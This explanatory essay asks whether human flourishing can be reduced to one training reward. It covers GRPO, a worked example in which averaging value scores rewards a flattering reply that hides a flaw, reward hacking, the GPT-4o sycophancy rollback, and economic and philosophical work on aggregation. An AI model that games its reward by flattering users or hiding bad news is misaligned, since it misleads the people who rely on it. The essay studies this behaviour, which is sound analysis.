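# Can human flourishing be reduced to one score without distorting what an AI model learns?

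## What does it mean to turn flourishing into one score?

Human flourishing means that a person's life goes well across several dimensions, not only that they feel good. Surveys measure it, many governments consider such measures when they make policy, and researchers have recently proposed it as a goal for AI. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that developers should build systems that actively support flourishing as well as systems that avoid harm.

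Training usually needs a single number to maximise, but a good life has several parts, so someone has to combine a score for each part into one number, a step called scalarization. Any such number sets how much of a gain in one part of life makes up for a loss in another. Whether a model trained on it still learns to serve the whole person depends on what goes into the number, how the parts are combined, and how training uses the result.

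### Flourishing and its dimensions

The Global Flourishing Study surveys the same people every year. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports its first wave, which covered 202,898 people in 22 countries. It defines flourishing as the degree to which "all aspects of a person's life are good", including the person's community and surroundings. By this definition, someone can flourish in one respect and not in another, and any questionnaire captures only some of the aspects. *Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) keeps the definition and adds mainland China, which brings the first wave to nearly 208,000 people.

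The study's index covers six domains: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. People answer two questions per domain, each on a scale from 0 to 10. For example, they rate how satisfied they are with life as a whole and how often they worry about meeting normal monthly expenses. *Childhood Bereavement, Adverse and Positive Childhood Experiences, and Flourishing* describes two versions of the index. One averages the answers to the ten questions in the first five domains, and the other also includes the two questions about money. Money is kept separate because it is a means of sustaining the other five domains over time.

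*The psychometric network of individual flourishing* compares the six domains with two well-known alternatives. The sociologist Corey Keyes divides flourishing into emotional, psychological and social well-being, while the psychologist Martin Seligman divides it into positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Most theorists agree that flourishing has several dimensions, but not on which ones. Older disagreements about what makes a life good underlie these lists. Laukkonen and colleagues sort the answers into four families: pleasure and satisfaction, the fulfilment of desires, a list of things that are good for people whether or not they want them, and the exercise of virtues and human capacities.

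Lists written for AI systems differ again, because they cover what an assistant does to a person rather than how the person's life is going. HumaneBench, a test from the organisation Building Humane Technology, is based on eight principles. According to the technology publication Built In, they include respect for users' attention, meaningful choices, healthy relationships and honesty. None of the twelve survey questions covers attention, and none directly covers autonomy. Anyone who scores an assistant on flourishing therefore makes a large decision when choosing a list, before averaging anything.

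### How a reward trains a language model

A language model writes its answers with some randomness, so one prompt can produce many replies. A model's policy is the rule by which it chooses what to say. Developers first train a model on a large body of text and on examples of good answers, then adjust the policy by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this as a loop in which developers give the model a prompt, rate several of its responses, and update the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

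The ratings can come from a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is correct, or from a second language model that grades a reply against written criteria. They can also come from a reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers to estimate which reply a human rater would prefer. Each score that enters the reward is a reward channel. OpenAI says it considers correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, among other things, and that the set of signals and "their relative weighting" shape the resulting behaviour.

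Many recent experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the current model writes a group of answers, and a grader scores every one. The algorithm then computes an "advantage" for each answer:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The updated model then writes new groups of answers, and the cycle repeats. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with others from the same prompt. Even a poor answer becomes more likely if the others in its group scored worse.

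### A business plan with a fatal flaw

Suppose a user shows an assistant a business plan and asks whether to quit a job for it. The plan would fail because every sale would lose money. Graders score each reply from 0 to 1 on four values: autonomy (whether it leaves the decision with the user), attention (whether it respects the user's time and focus), relationships (whether it supports the user's ties to other people), and honesty (whether it gives a true picture).

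One reply is short and warm. It praises the user's plan, tells them to trust their own judgement, suggests sharing the news with family, and hides a flaw in the plan. A balanced reply gently points out the flaw, but it takes longer to read, puts some pressure on the user to wait, and says less about family.

| Reply | Autonomy | Attention | Relationships | Honesty | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
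| Reassuring | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
| Balanced | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

A reply's four scores, listed separately, form its reward vector. Developers commonly multiply each score by a weight and add the results to get one number. A plain average gives each score a weight of one quarter, and it ranks the reassuring reply first.

Weights also set the trade-off rate, which is how much of one value makes up for losing a unit of another. Economists call this the marginal rate of substitution. In a weighted sum, the amount of autonomy that makes up for a lost unit of honesty is the honesty weight divided by the autonomy weight, so with equal weights the rate is one for one. The reassuring reply scores 0.5 lower than the balanced one on honesty but 0.3 higher on each of the other three values, or 0.9 in all, so its total is higher when the weights are equal. When high scores on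 some values make up for a low score on another, it is called compensation. If the other three weights stay equal, the balanced reply scores higher only when honesty weighs more than 1.8 times as much as each of them.

Without weights or some other rule for combining the scores, the two answers have no order to flip. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that vectors alone do not give a complete ranking of policies. They do give a partial ranking, in which one policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates make up the Pareto front. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) applies the idea to trucks that have to balance safety, time and energy. On the front, a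 truck can save more time only by being less safe or using more energy. Replies can be compared the same way. Neither answer to the would-be founder dominates the other, since one is better on honesty and the other is better on everything else. A reply that scored 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7 would dominate both.

Suppose a fairly candid model is trained on the plain average with GRPO, and of eight sampled answers, six are balanced and two are reassuring. The group average is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.043, so each reassuring answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each balanced answer about −0.58. The update makes the reassuring answer, which hides the flaw, more likely and the balanced answer, which names it, less likely. Because the same model answers everyone else, the update also affects its replies to other prompts. Training reinforces a tendency to leave out bad news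 when the rest of the reply can be made pleasant.

The size of the gap hardly matters here. If the two kinds of reply had averaged 0.61 and 0.60, the advantages would have been the same, because dividing by the standard deviation puts small and large differences on the same scale. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that leaves out this division. Under Dr. GRPO, a small gap gives a correspondingly weak push in the same direction.

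The scores in the example are invented, but the behaviour occurs in practice. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an Anthropic analysis of conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy, which here includes unearned praise and unwillingness to push back, in 9% of these conversations and in 25% of those about relationships.

### Proxies and reward hacking

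The developers want the user to be better off, but the score they have is an average of four grades. A measurable score that stands in for the real goal is called a proxy. Reward hacking means raising the proxy in a way that sets back the real goal. The pattern is older than language models. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and climb in the ratings.

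In Skalse and colleagues' formal definition, a proxy and a true reward are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If the user is better off hearing about the flaw, "always reassure" and "always give the balanced reply" are such a pair, so the plain average is hackable. (The section on values that a score leaves out covers how hard it is to find a proxy that is not hackable.) *Correlated Proxies* (2024) later defined reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the policy it started from. A model that began with six candid answers in eight and finished with none would also meet that definition.

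### Ranking, reporting and training

How much damage a flawed average does depends on how people use it. Ranking is the mildest use. If an assistant has already drafted the two replies and a program shows the user the one with the higher average, at worst the user sees the worse draft.

A single score is also used for public reporting, where the harm comes from what readers conclude. The Global Flourishing Study publishes its countries' average scores with and without two questions about money. Including those questions moves Israel from fourth to second, Mexico from second to fourth, and India from twelfth to nineteenth, though nobody's life has changed. A reader who saw only one ranking could draw a firm conclusion from a result that depends on the choice of questions, so publishing both helps readers discount it. The MIT Media Lab and its partners take the same precaution with ImpactBench,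 a public benchmark of how AI models treat their users, and warn that "a single score never tells the whole story".

Training does not allow this second look, because GRPO uses only the combined score, not the separate 0.1 for honesty. Training on the score also repeatedly changes the behaviour being measured, so an error that would cause one bad choice in a ranking becomes a pattern in the model's behaviour. A composite that works well in a newspaper table can therefore be a poor training target.

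### Where the distortion enters

Distortion can come from the measurements, from the way they combine, or from the learner's response, and the three call for different repairs.

Measurement goes wrong when a channel tracks something other than the value it is named after. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make this complaint about training on immediate approval, because what people want to hear when they ask for advice about their lives often differs from what serves them in the long run. The business plan example has a less obvious version of the problem, since it gives 0.9 for autonomy to a reply that leaves the user to decide based on false information. A grader who counted informed choice might well score that reply lower, and if its autonomy score fell below 0.5, the plain average would favour the balanced reply with no change to the weights.

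Even if every grade is fair, the average can mislead because it hides the differences between replies with equal totals. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. With equal weights, the score lists (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have the same average, even if one stands for a correct answer in a messy format and the other for a neatly formatted wrong answer. They call reward hacking that arises from how reward channels are combined, even when each channel is valid, aggregation-induced reward hacking. Li and colleagues also attribute the failure to the combined reward rather than to any single channel.

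Something similar happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o markedly more sycophantic and the company withdrew it within days. The changes in the update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Combining the changes may not explain the whole effect, because OpenAI also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, which is a fault in the measurement.

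Good grading and a careful choice between two replies can't rule out a further problem, which comes from how the model responds to training. As training continues, the model may sample a reply that praises the plan without reservation and scores 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.0. Its average is 0.75, so GRPO will favour it over both replies in the table. GRPO would just as readily reinforce a reply that scored 0.8 on all four values, which would have a higher average. But the model has to write such a reply before GRPO can reward it, and explaining kindly and briefly why someone's plan will fail is harder than praising it.

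## Can different human goods be compared on one scale?

The plain average ranks the two replies to the would-be founder, and it would rank any other pair. Someone reading the replies might doubt that every pair can be ranked, or that a gain in autonomy is worth the same whatever else the reply contains. Economists have worked out what conditions a ranking must meet before one number can represent it, and philosophers disagree about whether human goods allow such a ranking.

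### When one number can stand for a ranking

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, start from an imaginary questionnaire in which a person says, for each pair of options, which is better or that the two are equally desirable. The ranking is complete if every pair gets one of these answers. It is transitive if, whenever the person ranks x at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, they also rank x at least as high as z. If there are finitely many options, any complete and transitive ranking can be expressed as numbers. The least desirable options get a 1, the least desirable of the rest get a 2, and so on until every option has a number.

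If scores can take any value between 0 and 1, there can be infinitely many replies to rank, and a third condition, continuity, helps. A ranking is continuous if an option that is at least as good as every member of a series is also at least as good as the option the series approaches. In the 1950s the economist Gérard Debreu proved that one number can represent any complete, transitive and continuous ranking of such score lists.

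A ranking that gives one good strict priority over another is not continuous. Suppose honesty always comes first and autonomy only breaks ties. A reply with honesty 0.6 and autonomy 0.2 then ranks above replies with autonomy 0.9 and honesty 0.59, 0.599, 0.5999 and so on, because each is slightly less honest. But it ranks below the limit of that sequence, a reply with honesty 0.6 and autonomy 0.9.

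Osborne and Rubinstein also prove that no numerical score, even one with sudden jumps, can represent this ranking. At each level of honesty, full autonomy ranks above none, so their scores must have a gap between them. Gaps for different levels of honesty cannot overlap, and every gap contains at least one fraction, so each level of honesty would need its own fraction. This is impossible because honesty can take any real value between 0 and 1, and there are more of those values than there are fractions.

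The problem disappears when graders round their scores. If they round to the nearest tenth, the smallest possible drop in the honesty score is 0.1, and the largest possible gain on the other three values combined is 3.0. Weighting honesty more than 30 times as heavily as each of the other values therefore gives it strict priority.

People's answers often break the second condition. Osborne and Rubinstein report that only 15% of roughly 1,300 responses to an online questionnaire were fully transitive. The questionnaire had 36 questions about pairs of holiday packages. A quarter of participants were inconsistent about three weekends in Paris, two of which were the same package with its features listed in a different order. When answers are intransitive, assigning each package a single score will contradict some of them.

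Even a perfect fit preserves only the order. Squaring a set of non-negative scores leaves the ranking unchanged but changes the gaps between them. GRPO uses those gaps, so a model can learn different things from two sets of scores with the same ranking. If three replies score 0, 0.5 and 1, the middle one has an advantage of zero. After squaring, they score 0, 0.25 and 1, and the middle one has an advantage of about −0.39, so training discourages it.

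### What a weighted sum needs

A ranking must meet stricter conditions to be expressed as a weighted sum than as a single number. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a text on decision theory, explains why with a choice between a small central flat and a larger, cheaper one in the suburbs. If someone adds up the pros and cons for location, size and cost, the suburban flat wins by 0 to −2. If they also score a short commute and getting up later, the central flat wins by the same margin, but only because the good location is counted again.

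The values on the list must satisfy strong separability, which means that when two options have the same scores on some values, their ranking doesn't depend on what those shared scores are. *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (Wakker, 1988) gives an exact version of a theorem that Debreu proved in 1960. If at least three values affect the ranking, a continuous overall score that adds up a separate term for each value exists exactly when the ranking is complete, transitive, continuous and strongly separable. If only two values affect it, a further condition is needed. Each term can be nonlinear, so a weighted sum of raw scores is a special case.

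Separability makes a score much simpler to specify. Ten yes-or-no concerns have 1,024 combinations, but an additive score needs at most 20 numbers, one for each possible answer. Under mild conditions, separability also determines the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, because two additive scores for the same ranking can differ only in their unit and zero point. Neither affects the advantages that GRPO computes.

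The four values in the business plan example are not separable. Suppose two replies both explain the flaw clearly and score 0.9 on honesty. One leaves the decision fully to the user but takes longer to read, so it scores 0.9 on autonomy and 0.6 on attention. The other is quicker and more directive, and scores 0.5 on autonomy and 0.8 on attention. It is reasonable to prefer the first, since the user knows the facts and gets to decide. Suppose instead that both replies hide the flaw and score 0.1 on honesty, with the other scores unchanged. A choice made without knowing about the flaw is less autonomous, so the extra 0.4 of autonomy is worth little and the quicker reply may be better.

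No weighted sum can match both judgements. The first requires 0.4 times the autonomy weight to exceed 0.2 times the attention weight, and the second requires the opposite. Applying a curve to each grade before adding doesn't help, because the same difference would still have to be positive in one case and negative in the other.

Sometimes more of a good thing makes the whole worse. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) notes in *The Possibility of Parity* that too much pleasure can unbalance a life, so adding pleasure and changing nothing else may not make a life better. Likewise, if the founder doesn't know about the flaw, urging them to trust their own judgement may only make them quit sooner.

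One repair is to let the values interact. If the autonomy score is multiplied by the honesty score before averaging, the reassuring reply's autonomy score falls from 0.9 to 0.09 and the balanced reply's from 0.6 to 0.36. With equal weights, the balanced reply then has the higher average, about 0.54 against 0.50. A single number can therefore still work here, as long as it isn't a sum of values scored separately.

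The other repair is to change the list. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests that when preferences are not separable, the list may not name what the person ultimately cares about. A developer could, for example, replace "autonomy" with "informed choice". But hiding the flaw would then lower two scores, which is right only if deception is bad in itself and also harms the user's choice. Otherwise the developer repeats the mistake about the commute.

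### The case against comparison

Both theorems assume completeness, which many philosophers reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses "incommensurable" for two options when neither is better and they are not equally good either. The philosopher Joseph Raz's example is a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. The case for incommensurability, which Chang calls the small-improvement argument, runs as follows:

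1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The legal career with slightly higher pay is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, any improvement to one would make it better than the other. So they are not equally good, and none of the three usual relations holds.

One objection is that one career really is better, or the two are equal, and people just can't tell. Chang replies that someone comparing a cup of coffee with a cup of jasmine tea may find that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would beat the first tea but not the coffee. People can hardly fail to know which of two drinks tastes better to them. This reply is strong for matters of taste but weaker for careers, where a person has no special authority. For careers, Chang relies on cases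 such as a hiring committee that has studied two philosophers' work thoroughly and has positive grounds for judging neither more talented.

The argument matters for training because a single score must either rate two replies as equal or rank one above the other. Suppose one good reply takes the founder through the figures, another asks what they want from working life, and neither is better. If the two start with equal scores, making a sentence in the first slightly clearer puts it ahead. GRPO then favours the first, however small the gap, and over many updates the model could stop giving the second kind of reply, even though the clearer sentence didn't make the first reply better than the second.

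Chang argues that such options can still be compared. She proposes a fourth relation, parity, which holds between two comparable things when neither is better and they are not equal. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they are not equally creative. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, from Michelangelo down to a very bad one she names Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly comparable with Talentlessi, because he is more creative. A tiny change in one respect seems too small to make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

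Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that Chang's argument has the same fault as arguments that seem to prove, by tiny steps, that a man with a full head of hair is bald, because "comparable" is a vague word. Chang thinks it is not vague, since things do not seem to be more or less comparable. She also limits the argument to values that people can balance against each other. Under a rule that ranks one state above another only if someone gains and nobody loses, well-being levels of (10, 9) and (9, 10) are incomparable. A small improvement to the second state gives (10, 10), which ranks above (10, 9), so a single step can make two incomparable states comparable.

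Other arguments concern how comparing goods affects the goods themselves. Raz imagines someone being offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. He thinks people resent such an offer partly because refusing to weigh companionship against money is part of what having a companion means. Chang objects that incommensurability then seems to depend on which social conventions a person has joined. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson considers someone who can save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship. She argues that in ordinary moral thinking, the person considers what they owe to their mother and to their friend, and has no use for comparing the overall worth of the two. Chang answers that some situations do demand such comparisons, and that two goods can be comparable without sharing a common property.

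The philosopher Martha Nussbaum separates the question of what to do from what she calls the tragic question: whether any available option is free of serious wrong. The tragic question still applies even if every pair of options has a best answer. Poor parents, for example, may rightly decide to keep a child out of school because the family needs the child's wages. The tragic question leads us to ask why parents face this choice, which we would miss if we asked only which option is better. Nussbaum cites the Indian state of Kerala, which changed school hours and offered meals so that fewer families had to choose between schooling and wages.

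Such losses do not prove that the options are incomparable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher James Griffin warned against mistaking irreplaceable losses for incommensurable ones. A person who prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate may still miss the chocolate. Nussbaum's cases show that a total can rank the right option highest without recording what was lost by choosing it.

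### Capabilities and partial rankings

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen's account of well-being does not require a complete ranking. Sen defines a capability as a person's real freedom to do or be something they have reason to value. Someone who fasts and someone who starves may eat equally little, but only the first could have eaten more. Income is a poor guide to capability because a disabled person may need more money than others to get around the same city. The approach has several dimensions because being well nourished, taking part in public life and having friends are different freedoms.

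Sen argues that such dimensions often support only a partial ranking, which can still be useful. As with the replies, one life ranks above any other that it dominates. If people can agree on a range of reasonable weights, they can also rank any pair whose order stays the same across that range. In the business plan example, the order of the two replies reverses when the weight on honesty reaches 1.8 times the other weights. If the reasonable range is 2 to 4 times, the balanced reply ranks higher. If it is 1 to 3 times, the replies stay unranked, and a developer who picks 2 is adding a judgment that people haven't agreed on.

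A partial ranking can also guide choice. Sen's rule is to choose an option that is not worse than any other, even if it is not the best. Critics reply that a series of such choices can leave a person worse off. Someone could leave a musical career for law, then leave law for a musical career slightly worse than the first, without ever choosing an option worse than the one they have. Defenders say a career goes well only if a person sticks to it, so the reasons for choosing one also count against constant switching.

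Sen and Nussbaum disagree about whether to fix the list of capabilities. Nussbaum has proposed ten, including life, bodily health, practical reason, affiliation, play and control over one's environment. She holds that a just society must bring everyone up to a threshold in each, and that plenty of one cannot make up for too little of another. She leaves the list open to revision and lets each country spell out the details.

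Sen objects to one permanent list of important freedoms chosen by theorists, because the right items depend on the list's purpose, circumstances change, and the public should take part in the choice. He accepts lists made for a particular purpose, and he helped design the Human Development Index. Nussbaum answers that freedom without a list is too vague to protect anyone, because some freedoms are trivial and others, such as the freedom to pollute, harm people.

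During a training run, a reward must contain a definite set of channels, and any value left out has a weight of zero. This supports Nussbaum's demand for a list with specific content. But an assistant that helps with tax forms and one that talks to lonely people affect different parts of life, so Sen's doubts about a single list also apply.

### Replies from the other side

People choose between careers, and governments choose between hospitals and parks, so many economists say that trade-off rates exist even if no one likes to state them. The same argument applies to an assistant, which has to choose which reply to send. But a single choice doesn't establish a rate. If someone picks the balanced reply, and their values do add up with equal weights on the other three, their honesty weight is at least 1.8 times as large as the others. Narrowing that minimum to a rate takes many consistent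 choices. Choosing an option also doesn't show that it was better. Raz holds that when two options are incommensurable, a person has good enough reason to take either.

The philosopher John Broome explains hard cases differently. He suggests that "better than" may be vague, as "bald" is. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs will not settle the matter. On this view, it is neither true nor false that the legal career is better, whereas believers in incommensurability say that it is false. Broome's main argument relies on a principle about comparisons that other philosophers have attacked with counterexamples. A simpler and perhaps stronger argument is that everyone already accepts that language is vague, so if vagueness explains the hard cases, there is no need for a more mysterious relation.

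A developer who has to choose weights faces much the same difficulty on either view. If "better" is vague, a precise honesty weight sets a sharp boundary where none exists, much as a legal age of adulthood does. If the replies are on a par, the same weight imposes a ranking that doesn't exist. Either way, no fact makes 1.9 a more accurate weight than 1.7, although the two weights train the model in opposite directions.

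Some comparisons between different goods are very easy. Mozart was more creative than a terrible sculptor, even though music and sculpture have little in common, and Chang notes that an outstanding example of one good can almost always be compared with a feeble example of another. Hiding a fatal flaw to save the founder ten seconds of reading is plainly a bad trade. Difference alone therefore does not make values incomparable, and a score can be right about many cases while being arbitrary about the close ones.

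### Arrow's theorem with values in place of voters

Suppose graders can say only which reply is better on each value, and not by how much. The values then resemble voters who each submit a ranking. Osborne and Rubinstein use this set-up to show how majority rule fails:

| Value | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | A | B | C |
| Attention | B | C | A |
| Autonomy | C | A | B |

If reply A beats reply B on two out of three values, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, then preferring the reply that wins on more values creates a cycle. No single scale can represent those preferences, because each reply would need a higher score than the one it beats.

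In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the fault does not lie with majority rule alone. Steedman and Krause (1986), in an essay on Goethe's *Faust*, applied the theorem to a single person torn between several considerations. With at least three options, no rule for combining rankings meets all of these conditions:

- The overall ranking is complete and transitive.
- The rule works for every possible set of rankings.
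- If one reply is ahead on every value, it is ahead overall.
- The order of two replies depends only on how those two compare on each value.
- No single value always decides the result.

A value that always decides the outcome would have strict priority over the rest. In *Intradimensional Single-Peakedness and the Multidimensional Arrow Problem*, List proves a related result for groups whose members each judge by several dimensions, showing that one dimension may come to dominate.

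Several writers have tried to drop one of Arrow's conditions. Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem*, follows the debate in engineering and in the philosophy of science, where scientists compare theories by accuracy, simplicity and other criteria. Some engineers argue that real criteria are too orderly to produce circular rankings, because less weight and more power are always better. Gaertner answers with four designs compared on weight, cost and power-to-weight ratio, where each criterion gives a sensible ranking but combining them still produces circular ones.

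Another option is the Borda count, which awards points for rank. A reply earns one point for each reply it beats on each value. With only the two original replies, the reassuring one wins by three points to one because it is ahead on three values. If three poor replies are added, the result can flip. When each is worse than the balanced reply on every value, and worse than the reassuring one on every value except honesty, the balanced reply wins by 13 to 12, although neither original reply has changed. In training, a model's bad drafts could therefore affect which of its better answers is reinforced.

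Rankings ignore the size of differences. A reply scoring 0.61, 0.61, 0.61 and 0.1 ranks the same against the balanced reply as the reassuring one does, though its advantages are tiny and its dishonesty is just as bad. Sen's solution is to allow comparisons of size between people, and *Multidimensional welfare aggregation* extends this to dimensions of a single person's welfare. Acceptable rules then exist, but which ones depends on what can be compared. To add up scores, a developer must be able to compare a gain in honesty with a gain in attention. To judge a reply by its weakest value, the developer must instead be able to compare levels, such as judging 0.1 for honesty to be worse than 0.9 for attention. The balanced reply wins under this second rule because its lowest score is 0.6, while the reassuring reply's is 0.1.

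Scoring everything from 0 to 1 and taking a plain average still involves such a judgement, because it treats the step from worst to best on honesty as exactly as important as the step from worst to best on attention. If honesty ran from 0 to 2 instead, the balanced reply would lead by 1.0 on honesty and trail by 0.9 on the rest, so it would have the higher average instead of the lower one.

The philosopher Jacob Stegenga doubts that scientists can make such comparisons, because he thinks most scientific criteria only rank the options. Gaertner and Nicolas Wüthrich are more hopeful and propose using the same set of verdicts for every criterion. Graders of AI replies could do this with words such as "poor" and "good". The method works only if a poor score for honesty is as bad as a poor score for attention, or if someone can say how much worse it is.

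Different values may not allow the same kind of measurement. The time a reply takes to read can be measured in minutes, with a true zero, so one reply can take twice as long as another. With honesty, we may be able to judge only that one reply is more honest than another, not by how much. Grading both from 0 to 1 hides this difference, because the grader decides the size of each step in honesty. Hedden and Nebel study how to combine dimensions with different types of scale in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*.

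## What have economists learned from well-being indices?

Since 1990, governments have used the Human Development Index (HDI), which combines years of life, years of schooling and dollars of income into one number for each country. Its designers had to decide how much extra schooling or income should count the same as an extra year of life, and economists have spent more than three decades working out what those decisions imply for real countries. In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), which publishes the index, replaced its plain average with a formula meant to limit how much a high score on one component can make up for a low score on another. The dispute that followed is directly relevant to how to combine scores for an AI system.

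### Why Haq wanted one number

The Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq launched the Human Development Reports when most economists judged a country's progress by its income per head. He wanted a rival figure "of the same level of vulgarity as GNP" but one that better reflected how people live (quoted in Democracy Uprising's *From Within the Labyrinth, A Call for Human Development*, 2005). Amartya Sen, who had discussed the idea with Haq since their student days in Cambridge, thought a single number too coarse, according to Harvard Magazine's *Amartya Sen proposes a measure of poverty that looks beyond income*.

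*A Decade of Human Development* (Sen, 2000) explains the resistance by comparing income's role in development economics to happiness's role in utilitarianism. Utilitarianism became the dominant moral theory partly because people accepted that only one thing could be valuable in itself, and happiness is a strong candidate if there can be only one. Income gained its hold on development economics in a similar way. Anyone who wanted to count health or schooling as well was told that judging by several things at once was messy. Haq's plan gave critics of the income measure a single number of their own.

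Sen helped to build the index despite these doubts, and he was won over when nearly every newspaper in the world covered the report, because the press seldom noticed UN reports. But he has never treated the number as the main product. In 2000 he wrote that it would be "a great mistake" to concentrate too much on it, and he later called it "a kind of appetizer" for the report's many tables. He also held that no expert can calculate the right weights, and that people have to argue about them in public.

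Haq was right that an index attracts attention. Alkire, in *Measures of Human Development*, says that institutions create such indices to attract policymakers, expose poor performance and give governments a reason to improve. Some governments now treat the index as a target. Brunei Darussalam has committed to measuring its quality of life with reference to the HDI and wants to be among the world's top ten countries by 2035, according to Zoundi, who works at UNDP's Human Development Report Office. The trade-offs within an index can then affect what a government does.

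### The old formula and the new one

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) describe the current method. Each quantity becomes a score between 0 and 1:

score = (actual value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

The scale for life expectancy runs from 20 to 85 years. The schooling score averages a score for the years of school children can expect (0 to 18) and one for the years adults have completed (0 to 15). The income scale runs from $100 to $75,000 per person, and UNDP takes the logarithm of income before scoring it because an extra dollar expands a poor person's capabilities more than a rich person's.

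Until 2010 the index was the arithmetic mean of the three scores. Since then it has been their geometric mean:

old HDI = (health + schooling + income) ÷ 3

new HDI = (health × schooling × income)^(1/3)

In 2023 Benin had a life expectancy of 60.8 years and an average income of $3,806. Its scores were 0.628 for health, 0.396 for schooling and 0.550 for income. The new formula combines these into 0.515, while the old one would have given 0.525. The two formulas give the same result when all three scores are equal, and their results differ more as the scores become less even. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 would get 0.63 from the old formula and 0.43 from the new one.

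### What a year of life is worth

Both formulas implicitly put a price on a year of life, called the trade-off rate between longevity and income. It is the amount of income a country could lose, after life expectancy rises by a year, before its HDI falls back to where it started.

Under the old formula, one more year of life adds 1/65 to the health score, because that scale spans 65 years. On today's income scale, a 1% rise in income adds about 0.01/6.62 to the income score, where 6.62 is the natural logarithm of 75,000 ÷ 100. A fall in income of 6.62/65, or roughly 10%, would therefore cancel out the extra year. The old formula thus values a year of life at about a tenth of average income in every country.

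The new formula multiplies the scores, so proportional changes matter. One more year raises the health score by a proportion of 1/(L − 20), where L is life expectancy. A 1% rise in income y raises the income score by a proportion of 0.01/ln(y/100). Setting the two against each other gives:

value of a year = y × ln(y/100) ÷ (L − 20)

For Benin this comes to about $340, or 8.9% of average income, compared with about $390 under the old formula.

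Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated how much average annual income an extra year of life expectancy was worth in the 2010 index, whose scales had different end points. It was worth $0.51 in Zimbabwe, the poorest country, $5.51 in Liberia, the next poorest, and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised average income in Zimbabwe by 52 cents a year and shortened life expectancy by a year would therefore have raised the country's HDI.

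The highest value was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although average income in the richest country was only 460 times that in the poorest. Under the old formula, the ratio would have been 460, because a year was worth the same share of income everywhere. Under the new formula, that share varied from less than 0.3% of income in Zimbabwe to about 10% in rich countries, which accounts for the remaining factor of about 37.

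Schooling had the opposite problem. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, calculated that the new index valued extra schooling at many times its economic returns. Ghislandi, Sanderson and Scherbov (2018), in *A Simple Measure of Human Development*, found much the same using the 2016 method. In Senegal, where adults had completed 2.8 years of school on average, one more year would have offset the loss of almost a quarter of national income in the index.

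### How a limit on compensation made longevity cheaper

UNDP changed the formula because the plain average let a high score in one dimension fully make up for a low score in another, however low. Rodríguez, then head of research at the Human Development Report Office, gives the example of a country with an HIV epidemic, which should put more emphasis on health than it did before. Under the old formula, a gain in health counted the same before and during the epidemic. With the geometric mean, a gain counts for more when the score is low.

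It may seem odd that this change made longevity less valuable. The reason becomes clear if we divide the value of a year under the new formula by its value under the old one, keeping the end points the same. Almost everything cancels:

new value ÷ old value = income score ÷ health score

The switch lowers the value of a year of life wherever the income score is lower than the health score. In Benin, the income score is 0.550 and the health score is 0.628, so dividing the first by the second gives a drop of about 12%. Ravallion found that the value fell in all but eight of the 169 countries in the 2010 index, which means that 161 countries had income scores below their health scores.

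The geometric mean gave priority to each country's weakest score, as its designers intended. In most countries, especially the poorest, that score was income. People who argue for the geometric mean usually give the example of a country with plenty of oil money and poor health care, but few countries are like that.

Zimbabwe is an extreme case because its income was close to the minimum on the index's scale. In a country with a life expectancy of 50, the index values a year of life at 0.16% of income if income is 5% above the minimum, 2.3% if it is twice the minimum, and 15% if it is a hundred times the minimum. The choice of minimum therefore strongly affects the value placed on a year of life in poor countries. Ravallion notes that different end points would have softened the effect of the new formula.

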